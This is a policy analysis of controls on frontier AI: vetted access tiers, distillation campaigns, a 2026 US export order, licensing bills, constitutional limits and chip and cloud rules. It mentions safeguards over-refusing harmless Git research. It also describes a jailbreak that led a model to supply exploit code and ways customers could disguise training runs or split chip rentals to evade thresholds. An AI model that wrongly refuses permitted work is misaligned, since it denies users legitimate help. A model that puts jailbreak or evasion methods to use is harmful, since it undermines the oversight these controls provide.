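The largest evasion campaigns that Anthropic has described aimed to copy its models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. MiniMax held more than 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers had used services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

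Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach without doing anything wrong. Anthropic said it identified the developers by linking accounts through their IP addresses, technical details of their requests and shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies. The links between accounts were therefore more revealing than the activity of any one account. Anthropic is describing its own competitors, and outsiders cannot check its claims against the traffic records.

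Distillation was still a problem in September, when Anthropic described it as often "industrial" in scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Fable 5.1 came with stronger protections against it, including a restriction that blocked one well-known technique. Anthropic applied the restriction to new accounts first because it would disrupt some existing customers' software.

Vetting makes this kind of evasion much harder inside a restricted tier. A reseller would need a separate verified identity for each false account, or would have to route all its customers' traffic through a few approved accounts. Anthropic limits the number of users in its two higher tiers and allows only members of the team named in the application, so a firm with 25 approved users and the traffic of several thousand would stand out. Serving outside customers without permission is grounds for removal.

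But these protections cover only the restricted tier, which customers do not currently need to build an agent. Fable is available to the public, and its limit on AI development concerns frontier models. Attackers have also operated without special access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's report of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built its own software around a commercially available model and automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

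Scale also affects detection. The distillation campaigns needed millions of exchanges, which gave Anthropic a lot of evidence to connect. A customer ordering one agent might need only a few hundred, all from an account in their own name, so a provider that is good at detecting mass copying could still miss the order.

Distillation also weakens access tiers over time. A developer that copies enough of a model's abilities can release the copy without any vetting, which gives refused customers an alternative. Blocking false accounts is therefore useful even if it does little to stop an individual order.

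### Independent researchers and small firms

The cyber programme is more open to outsiders than Glasswing was. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan and expect an answer in two days. But individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers, however good their record, so a researcher who works alone can confirm that a flaw is real but cannot get approval to develop attack tools. A firm with two certified testers may qualify for that approval.

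Researchers without approval face safeguards that sometimes block harmless work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April after asking Claude for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic has since reduced such errors. It estimated that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards would interrupt its coding users about 60% less often than Fable 5's earlier safeguards, partly because the newer model is allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them.

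Verification can fail without explanation. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant to OpenAI's security programme reports passing the identity check but then being told the account was unverified or ineligible. Support staff said they could neither find out why nor pass the case on. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. This is one user's account, and the cause may have been a software fault, but an applicant who cannot get a person to review the case has the same problem whether the refusal was deliberate or accidental.

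If providers copied these rules for AI development, independent safety researchers who build small dangerous agents would suffer most. They would need the most restricted tier, which individuals cannot enter under Anthropic's rules. A university could vouch for its own staff, but many people in this field work alone or in young organisations. The route for small testing firms would be a better model because it accepts past work and references from applicants without formal accreditation.

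RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need deeper access to find weaknesses as models become more sophisticated, yet nobody has agreed on how much access is enough. It adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. A researcher who tests a restricted version without knowing it could easily conclude that the full model is safer than it is.

### Power over who may build

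Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies can use the best tools. Selective access also benefits them commercially because they can still charge for a dangerous capability while restricting it. Approved companies get a head start over their rivals. It lasted 13 days for partners in the GPT-5.6 preview and about six months for Glasswing's first members, who had Mythos before the October tiers opened it to ordinary applicants.

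The usual reply is that the alternatives are worse. Releasing the unrestricted model to everyone would give it to criminals at the same time as defenders, and releasing it to nobody would deny defenders the chance to repair their systems first. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for graded access, but its criticism is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, whether they publish the criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. It also points out that restricting access is an old practice, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

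Anthropic's programme shows that a provider can meet part of this criticism. In six months, Anthropic went from giving access to a mostly unnamed group to publishing tiers, lists of acceptable evidence and target dates for most decisions. Applicants can now see what to prepare, and critics can identify requirements that seem unfair. The programme still lacks a decision-maker with no financial interest in the result.

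Government involvement adds an outside decision-maker but creates other problems. RUSI worries that without a shared standard, each company will have to negotiate alone with the US government, and that a company already in trouble will find it hard to refuse a request. It contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly the legal basis for officials to demand access to a model. The June export order also showed foreign customers that they could lose a model overnight. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, where no provider can control access by vetting customers.

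The conflict of interest would be greater in AI development than in security. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents themselves, so a tier for agent builders would let them decide which of their potential competitors could use the best tools. Refusal could also do more harm to a software start-up, which might lose its whole business, than to a biologist, who would still have many other instruments. An independent appeal body could help if it had the power to see the provider's reasons and order a new review, and if it acted quickly enough to be useful to a small company.

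Competition limits a provider's power to deny access because a refused firm can try another provider, but dishonest customers can do the same. Providers could share a list of the customers they have refused, as some businesses do with suspected fraudsters. That would make a correct refusal much harder to evade, but one provider's mistake could then exclude an honest developer from the whole market.

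## Government licensing, from the June 2026 export order to the bills in Congress

A government can ban an activity throughout its territory for anyone without a licence, so a customer refused by one domestic provider cannot switch to another. In June 2026 the US government imposed something close to a licence on two of Anthropic's models. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give officials permanent power to block dangerous models.

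### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government sent it a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Within a day, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

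The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic said it had to disable them for everyone to be sure of complying. It could hardly have verified every user's citizenship that evening. An account typically shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship, so a French engineer working in Chicago looks much like an American one. Business accounts are even harder to check, because the customer is a company and the users may be its staff or members of the public using its app.

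The government was worried about hacking. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it. Poireault reports that their technique led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code for exploiting one. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could not find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but the repair was also narrow. The company added a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though with more false alarms in ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards, the government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

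The episode showed that a government can take a model off the market within a day. It did not stop customers from ordering agents, because the complaint and the fix both concerned hacking. Anthropic objected that no provider can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

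### Nationality as a criterion

US export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A factory employer can comply by checking a few dozen engineers before showing them the drawings. A service open to the public would have to ask everyone for proof of citizenship, including the Americans whom the rule does not restrict. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

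Even perfect nationality checks would do little to prevent unapproved agents, because there is no obvious reason why Americans would be less likely than foreigners to ask for one. Nationality matters more when the danger is a foreign government, though an intelligence service can hire an American or buy a small American company. The rule also excludes foreign safety researchers who might have found the next jailbreak.

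Officials used a better criterion when they began to relax the order. They first allowed a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. An organisation is easier to check than millions of individuals, and officials can partly infer from its work why it wants the model.

The order also affected AI development inside Anthropic, which had been using Mythos 5 extensively in its own work. Foreign researchers lost access to the model, while their American colleagues could, in principle, have kept using it. A nationality rule could therefore considerably slow research at a company with many foreign staff, but it would not restrict what the remaining staff build.

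### Permission to train, to release or to sell development services

A government could control development itself by requiring permission before a training run. The regulator would have to judge the model before it exists, probably by its planned training compute. Such a licence could stop a company from pretraining a frontier model, but not a customer from building new software around an existing one.

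Under a release licence, the developer submits a finished model for testing and may sell it if it passes. The regulator can measure what the model does instead of guessing. But if the regulator refuses the licence, the developer still has the finished model, which staff can use and thieves can steal.

A licence to sell development services would apply to companies that build AI for others. It could require them to identify their customers, keep records of orders and refer certain orders to an official, such as orders for agents that spend money and hire people without human approval. Similarly, the state does not approve each prescription, but a pharmacist who carelessly fills forged ones can lose their licence. This is the only form of licence aimed directly at the customer's request, and the regulator would have far fewer providers than customers to inspect.

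Proposals to license AI predate the 2026 bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models before political opinion turned against regulation. A common objection is that licences protect the companies that already hold them, because a start-up cannot afford the same lawyers or wait as long for approval.

A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The bill text on congress.wiki lists "automated AI development capabilities" among the test results that officials would analyse before recommending standards or licensing requirements. The bill treats these capabilities as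 something to measure in a model, but it does not call for checks on what a service with those capabilities is asked to build.

### The executive order and the three bills

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, ten days before the export letter, set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to R&D World (2026), models qualify based on their hacking ability on a classified benchmark, which excludes the cheaper open-weight models for now. A model that was excellent at running companies but poor at hacking would also be excluded.

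R&D World cites an estimate that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A full 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of that gap.

The White House still prefers agreements. In September it announced a second order and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration has become more demanding. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

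That deadline appears in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the fullest comparison of the bills in Congress. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though a Senate draft would have done so as recently as September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

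| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main check | Would it reach an order for a business agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force but voluntary | Government access before release | No, only finished models with strong hacking ability |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Independent evaluation | No, only the finished model |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Approval before release | Only if approval came with conditions on what the model may build |
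| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government tests before internal or external use, with possible limits on development | Only if the order involved developing a frontier model |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, which vary with the developer's size. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards. Under this bill, an auditor might report that a model is alarmingly good at building agents, and the government could block the model, but a customer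 would not need permission to order an agent.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The bill concerns finished models, but a regulator might be able to use it to influence what customers can ask them to build. If approval can carry conditions, the regulator could refuse to approve a model unless its classifier also flagged orders for unsupervised business agents. The law would then require a block like the one in Fable 5, and a customer could not avoid it by switching to another approved model.

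The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in regulating development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. CAISI could also require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

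Suppose CAISI tried to use this power to limit agents to four workdays of work for each human workday. OpenAI's research organisation had reached 5.7 by November, so it would have to reduce its agents' hours or add people. It could reduce the hours without reducing the work by using faster agents. A rule that people must approve particular steps, such as the start of a large training run, would be harder to evade this way.

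None of this would apply to a furniture company's order for an agent, because the agent is not a frontier model. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might affect that order more than its licensing powers would. The rule would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a provider expected one business agent in 2,000 to cause $10 million of damage, the expected cost would be $5,000 per order. A provider earning $2,000 per order would have to charge more, add safeguards or decline. How well the rule works would depend on who counts as the developer after a customer has modified the agent, and on whether harm the customer wanted counts as unintended.

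The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, the rest would not take effect until July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

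Any of these systems would need a regulator with enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews an earlier blueprint for federal rules, argues that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, on which FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely. If five companies each released a model every 49 days and each review took 30 days, the regulator would handle about 37 reviews a year, with about three under way at a time. That seems feasible for a well-funded agency, but the regulator could not review every customer's order for an agent and would have to leave that work to licensed providers.

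The companies may also resist binding rules that they support in principle. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that the government should be able to block such releases.

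### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and American courts are especially suspicious of any requirement to get permission before speaking. Whether an AI licence is such a requirement depends on what the licence covers.

The closest precedents are court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the government required an export licence before anyone could publish certain encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule. In 1999 two of three federal appeals judges held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment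 protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when it runs.

Requiring a licence to release model weights is probably easier to defend than the encryption rule was, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, and nobody learns much by reading billions of weights. A model's answers are closer to ordinary speech because people read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open.

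If courts did treat a model's release as speech, a licensing system would need strict procedures to survive a legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either approve a film quickly or go to court to justify refusing it. The June export letter, which gave no detailed reasons, would have had trouble meeting that standard. MONITOR would be more likely to survive a challenge with short deadlines, published criteria and a quick appeal to a judge.

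Restrictions on research can also restrict speech. Explaining how to train a model is speech, while running a training job is mainly conduct, like handling a dangerous pathogen, for which Congress already requires registration. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. An automated AI development service both runs experiments and writes explanations. A law that stopped it from running a certain experiment would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that stopped it from answering a question about the experiment.

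Anthropic's own restrictions do not raise this First Amendment problem, because the amendment does not bind private companies. But the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that government officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech. If White House threats led a provider to refuse lawful questions about AI research, the provider might be able to bring a claim under *Vullo*, even if both sides called the arrangement voluntary.

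Other parts of the Constitution affect who can make the rules and how they enforce them. A president cannot impose a general licensing requirement for AI without legal authority, which helps explain why the president asked for cooperation in the 2 June order. Congress has already delegated broad powers over exports. Its main export statute exempts decisions made under it from much of the court review that agency decisions usually face, though a company can still raise constitutional objections.

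One question about the SAFE AI Act is how much Congress can leave to CAISI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Congress must clearly authorise an agency to make certain decisions of great economic importance. A limit on how fast AI may improve would be such a decision, so it helps that the draft explicitly mentions growth in capabilities. Placing evaluators inside companies could also prompt a Fourth Amendment objection, since inspectors often need a warrant to enter business premises. Courts allow exceptions for closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but frontier AI has no comparable history of inspection.

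### Moving abroad, staying small and keeping a model in-house

A large American developer would find it hard to avoid a US licensing requirement by moving abroad. It would have to relocate staff and computing power, and Congress could still regulate what it sold to American customers. A customer who wants an agent could avoid the requirement much more easily by opening an account with a foreign provider. US chip export controls make it harder for foreign companies to train rival frontier models, but they do not stop a provider from building an agent around a model it already has.

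Thresholds based on company size create other gaps. The June draft behind FRONTIER defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. A start-up that had sold nothing could spend $3 billion of investors' money on training and stay below that line. A company whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2027 to $4 billion in 2028 would also remain below it until January 2029. Congress could close much of this gap by also counting spending or training compute, and by combining the revenue of companies under common ownership.

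Most customers who order business agents would never need such tricks, because lawmakers set size thresholds to exempt small firms, and a small firm can build a capable agent from another company's approved model. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover these firms would subject much of the software industry to a law written for a few companies.

Internal use is the easiest way around a release licence, because a company that never releases a model does not need approval. The company could still use the model to do research, run parts of its own business and build less capable products for customers. A customer who orders an agent from an automated AI development service may never have access to the model that built it. Under a law like MONITOR, the most capable model involved could therefore remain unlicensed.

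In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate, in a letter that ARI (2026) published, for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act's internal tests would follow that approach, and a company would find it harder to hide a model from evaluators who worked in the building.

The timing of those tests still depends on when internal deployment begins. Researchers often try partly trained versions of a model, and a useful version can gradually become part of their daily work while the company still calls it an experiment. The law could count a model as deployed as soon as staff use it for anything other than testing that model. That would require a government test before the model wrote code for its successor, but it would also delay many harmless experiments.

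## Controls on who may buy chips and rent computing power

Licensing AI companies or their models has little effect on developers in other countries. But most serious developers want chips that American companies design, and the US government has restricted sales of the best ones for years. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted some renting of computing power. Officials wrote these rules to keep China and other rivals from using American chips for weapons, spying and hacking, not to control what customers order from an automated AI development service. A government worried about unapproved agents might still start with these controls, because chips are much easier to count than requests or programs.

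### Why governments regulate chips

A trained model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest open-weight models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The chips that train a frontier model are much harder to hide. Barnett, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 of them. At eight chips per 130-kilogram server, the servers for 10,000 chips weigh more than 160 tonnes, and the chips alone draw about 7 megawatts.

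A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Governments can therefore monitor production at a few sites. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, though Barnett expects that finding chips already sold will be considerably harder than tracking new ones.

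This advantage shrinks once a model exists, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, since they could improve AI methods quickly just by running. An automated AI development service uses such models.

### Rules on buying chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the main US rules. It rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800.

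Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse licences to send such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and fall below a limit on memory speed. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, enough for five training clusters of the larger size Barnett mentions.

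The January rule also requires a Chinese data centre that buys the chips to screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These checks are mainly about who uses the chips. Apart from existing bans on certain military and weapons uses, they put no limit on what a permitted user may build.

The bureau still presumes that it will refuse licences to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, a stricter policy than their parents face at home. Some exporters had doubted that these subsidiaries needed licences, after the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of rules issued that January. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed on 31 May that they do. The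 requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is, so exporters have to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

The bureau expected the January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. A small office can handle that, but checking every order given to an AI agent would take thousands of reviewers.

### Rules on renting them

For years, companies barred from buying restricted chips could legally rent access to them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without importing any.

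In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies and their foreign resellers would have had to record customers' names, addresses, sources of payment and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. This reporting duty rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, which suggests that they still have no general duty to report it.

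Congress has also considered regulating remote access directly. The House first passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, according to Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), and passed a new version on 12 January 2026. Congress Docket records a vote of 369 to 22. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill would let officials extend export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It would not impose those controls itself. In August the bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

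The Bureau of Industry and Security then acted under its existing powers. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the sale of a chip depend on who will later use it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Tokyo buys chips to serve local banks and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

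This is the closest US law now comes to requiring cloud companies to check their customers. They must investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. As with the January rule, a customer with acceptable owners may order any kind of agent.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. That is too few to pretrain a frontier model in a reasonable time, but far more than most businesses would need to build and run an agent. The rule counts chips in separate data centres together if the operator has linked them to work as one.

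It is unclear whether the rule applies to data centres inside the United States. The text refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Shipping a chip from a California warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. If the rule does not apply there, a Chinese company could still rent American chips in America, which is the problem the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act described.

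### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

Prosecutors have documented several smuggling schemes. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with exporting 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through other countries, using a Florida company that called itself a property business but had never handled a property sale. The next month it announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips.

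The total is probably much larger. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These figures are very uncertain, and Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply records that investigators would normally use to find them.

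Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because he had strong commercial reasons to deny it, but it does not help estimate how much is smuggled.

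Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. Nobody has publicly established how many, if any, went to China, but one in twenty would be 15,000, more than the smaller of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model.

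Developers can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to all three countries, and to Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter reports the sale.

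A Chinese customer could still try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres. This would seriously handicap pretraining, because the chips need to exchange large amounts of data constantly. It would matter much less for running agents, which can work separately. The customer could also rent through a company that appears to belong to someone else, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the data centre investigates who owns its customers.

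The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. The bureau does not consider them the same kind of security threat. But the chips used for recommendations can often train language models too, so a retailer that rents 5,000 of them could use some to train a language model.

Chinese companies can also buy chips from Huawei, because US controls on finished American chips do not cover them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared large systems from Huawei and Nvidia in 2025. Huawei's system had 384 chips and Nvidia's had 72. Huawei's had about 1.7 times the computing performance but used nearly four times as much electricity. Each Huawei chip therefore had slightly less than a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip. A buyer with enough space and electricity can make up the difference by using more chips, provided Huawei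 can make them. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At the performance ratio above, those would be equivalent to roughly 60,000 Nvidia chips. Huawei's output may be considerably higher now.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, compiled a dataset of large AI clusters in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the dataset's computing performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners publish little, so China's true share could be quite different. A country with 15% of the total would be at a serious disadvantage in training the largest models but would still have enough chips to run a great many business agents.

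### What a cloud company can observe

A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips a customer rents, which type, and for how long. This is enough to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. A customer who rents 4,096 H200s for 30 days can perform at most about 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision. Training runs often achieve 30% to 50% of the maximum, so the likely total is 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

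The company can also measure electricity use and network traffic, which often reveal the general type of work. In pretraining, each group of chips processes some of the text, and then all the groups combine their corrections to the parameters before moving on. Calculation and communication therefore alternate regularly, possibly for weeks, and a burst of data goes to storage whenever the developer saves a copy of the model. When a finished model answers users, its traffic is less regular and usually rises and falls with the working day, and its copies send little data to one another.

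Reinforcement learning mixes two kinds of computing. Most of the chips may be generating attempts at tasks, which looks like answering users, while others periodically update the parameters and send out a new version. A cloud company might recognise this combination, but it could not tell from the traffic whether the model was practising chess, tax returns or the management of a simulated company, which is the most important fact for the imaginary order in the opening section.

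To learn more, the company would have to read the customer's code, data or model outputs. Cloud contracts usually restrict this, because customers store trade secrets and medical records on the same services. Some chips support confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. A government could require customers to submit their code for inspection, but inspectors would need a lot of skill to understand it, and honest customers would have to expose their most valuable work.

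The recommender exemption could be hard to enforce because training a large recommender system, like training a language model, involves many chips working together for long periods. An engineer might notice differences in the traffic, but proving that a retailer had trained a language model would probably require access to the retailer's files.

Customers can disguise their work too. A developer could add pauses and meaningless traffic to a pretraining run, or divide the run among cloud companies that do not share records. These methods waste expensive chip time, which deters developers from training a very large model secretly. Someone training a small business agent wouldn't need to disguise the work, because it already looks ordinary.

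### Orders that run on the provider's chips

The cloud company knows even less when the customer uses an automated AI development service. A furniture company that orders an agent, for example, doesn't buy or rent chips itself. It sends a request to the provider, which does the work on its own machines or on ones it rents from a cloud company. If the provider rents 20,000 chips and handles thousands of orders a day, the cloud company sees one large customer with a lot of varied traffic. It has no record of the furniture company and no reason to be suspicious.

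Chip controls do almost nothing to stop a customer from ordering an AI agent from an American provider of automated AI development. The provider can buy chips at home without an export licence, and one agent needs too few to attract attention. The provider is also the only party in the supply chain that has read the request. Asking the cloud company to identify the customer would duplicate a check that the provider can make more easily and with more information.

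The November rule might occasionally apply if the customer were Chinese. It covers computing power that a data centre supplies "to or for" a company from a listed country, including indirect access, and officials might decide that this includes work by an automated AI development service. But if building an agent took 64 H200s for a week, their combined score would be about a million, one-twelfth of the threshold. The provider would have to run about a dozen such jobs for Chinese companies at once to reach the threshold, and it could avoid that by queuing them.

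Chip controls have more influence over where a refused customer can go. A foreign provider with few good chips will be slower, more expensive or unable to train its own frontier model, which makes it a worse alternative to an American provider that enforces a development limit. This helps only a little if the foreign provider can run a capable open-weight model on a few servers. The 400 A100s in the Florida case would be a tiny cluster for pretraining, but if eight of them could run 50 business agents at once, all 400 could run 2,500.

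The US government already makes chip export licences for China depend on whether the buyer screens its customers. It could go further and require a foreign provider to keep records of development orders and refuse orders for unsupervised business agents. This would extend a development limit to companies that are otherwise hard to reach under American law. The bureau would need inspectors who could examine the orders, and it could enforce the condition by refusing further chips to a provider that broke it. It would have much less influence over a provider that already had enough chips or bought them from Huawei.

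## A draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs and the research behind them

A country that makes its own AI chips, or already has enough of them, has little reason to obey American export rules, so its government would have to agree to a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does.

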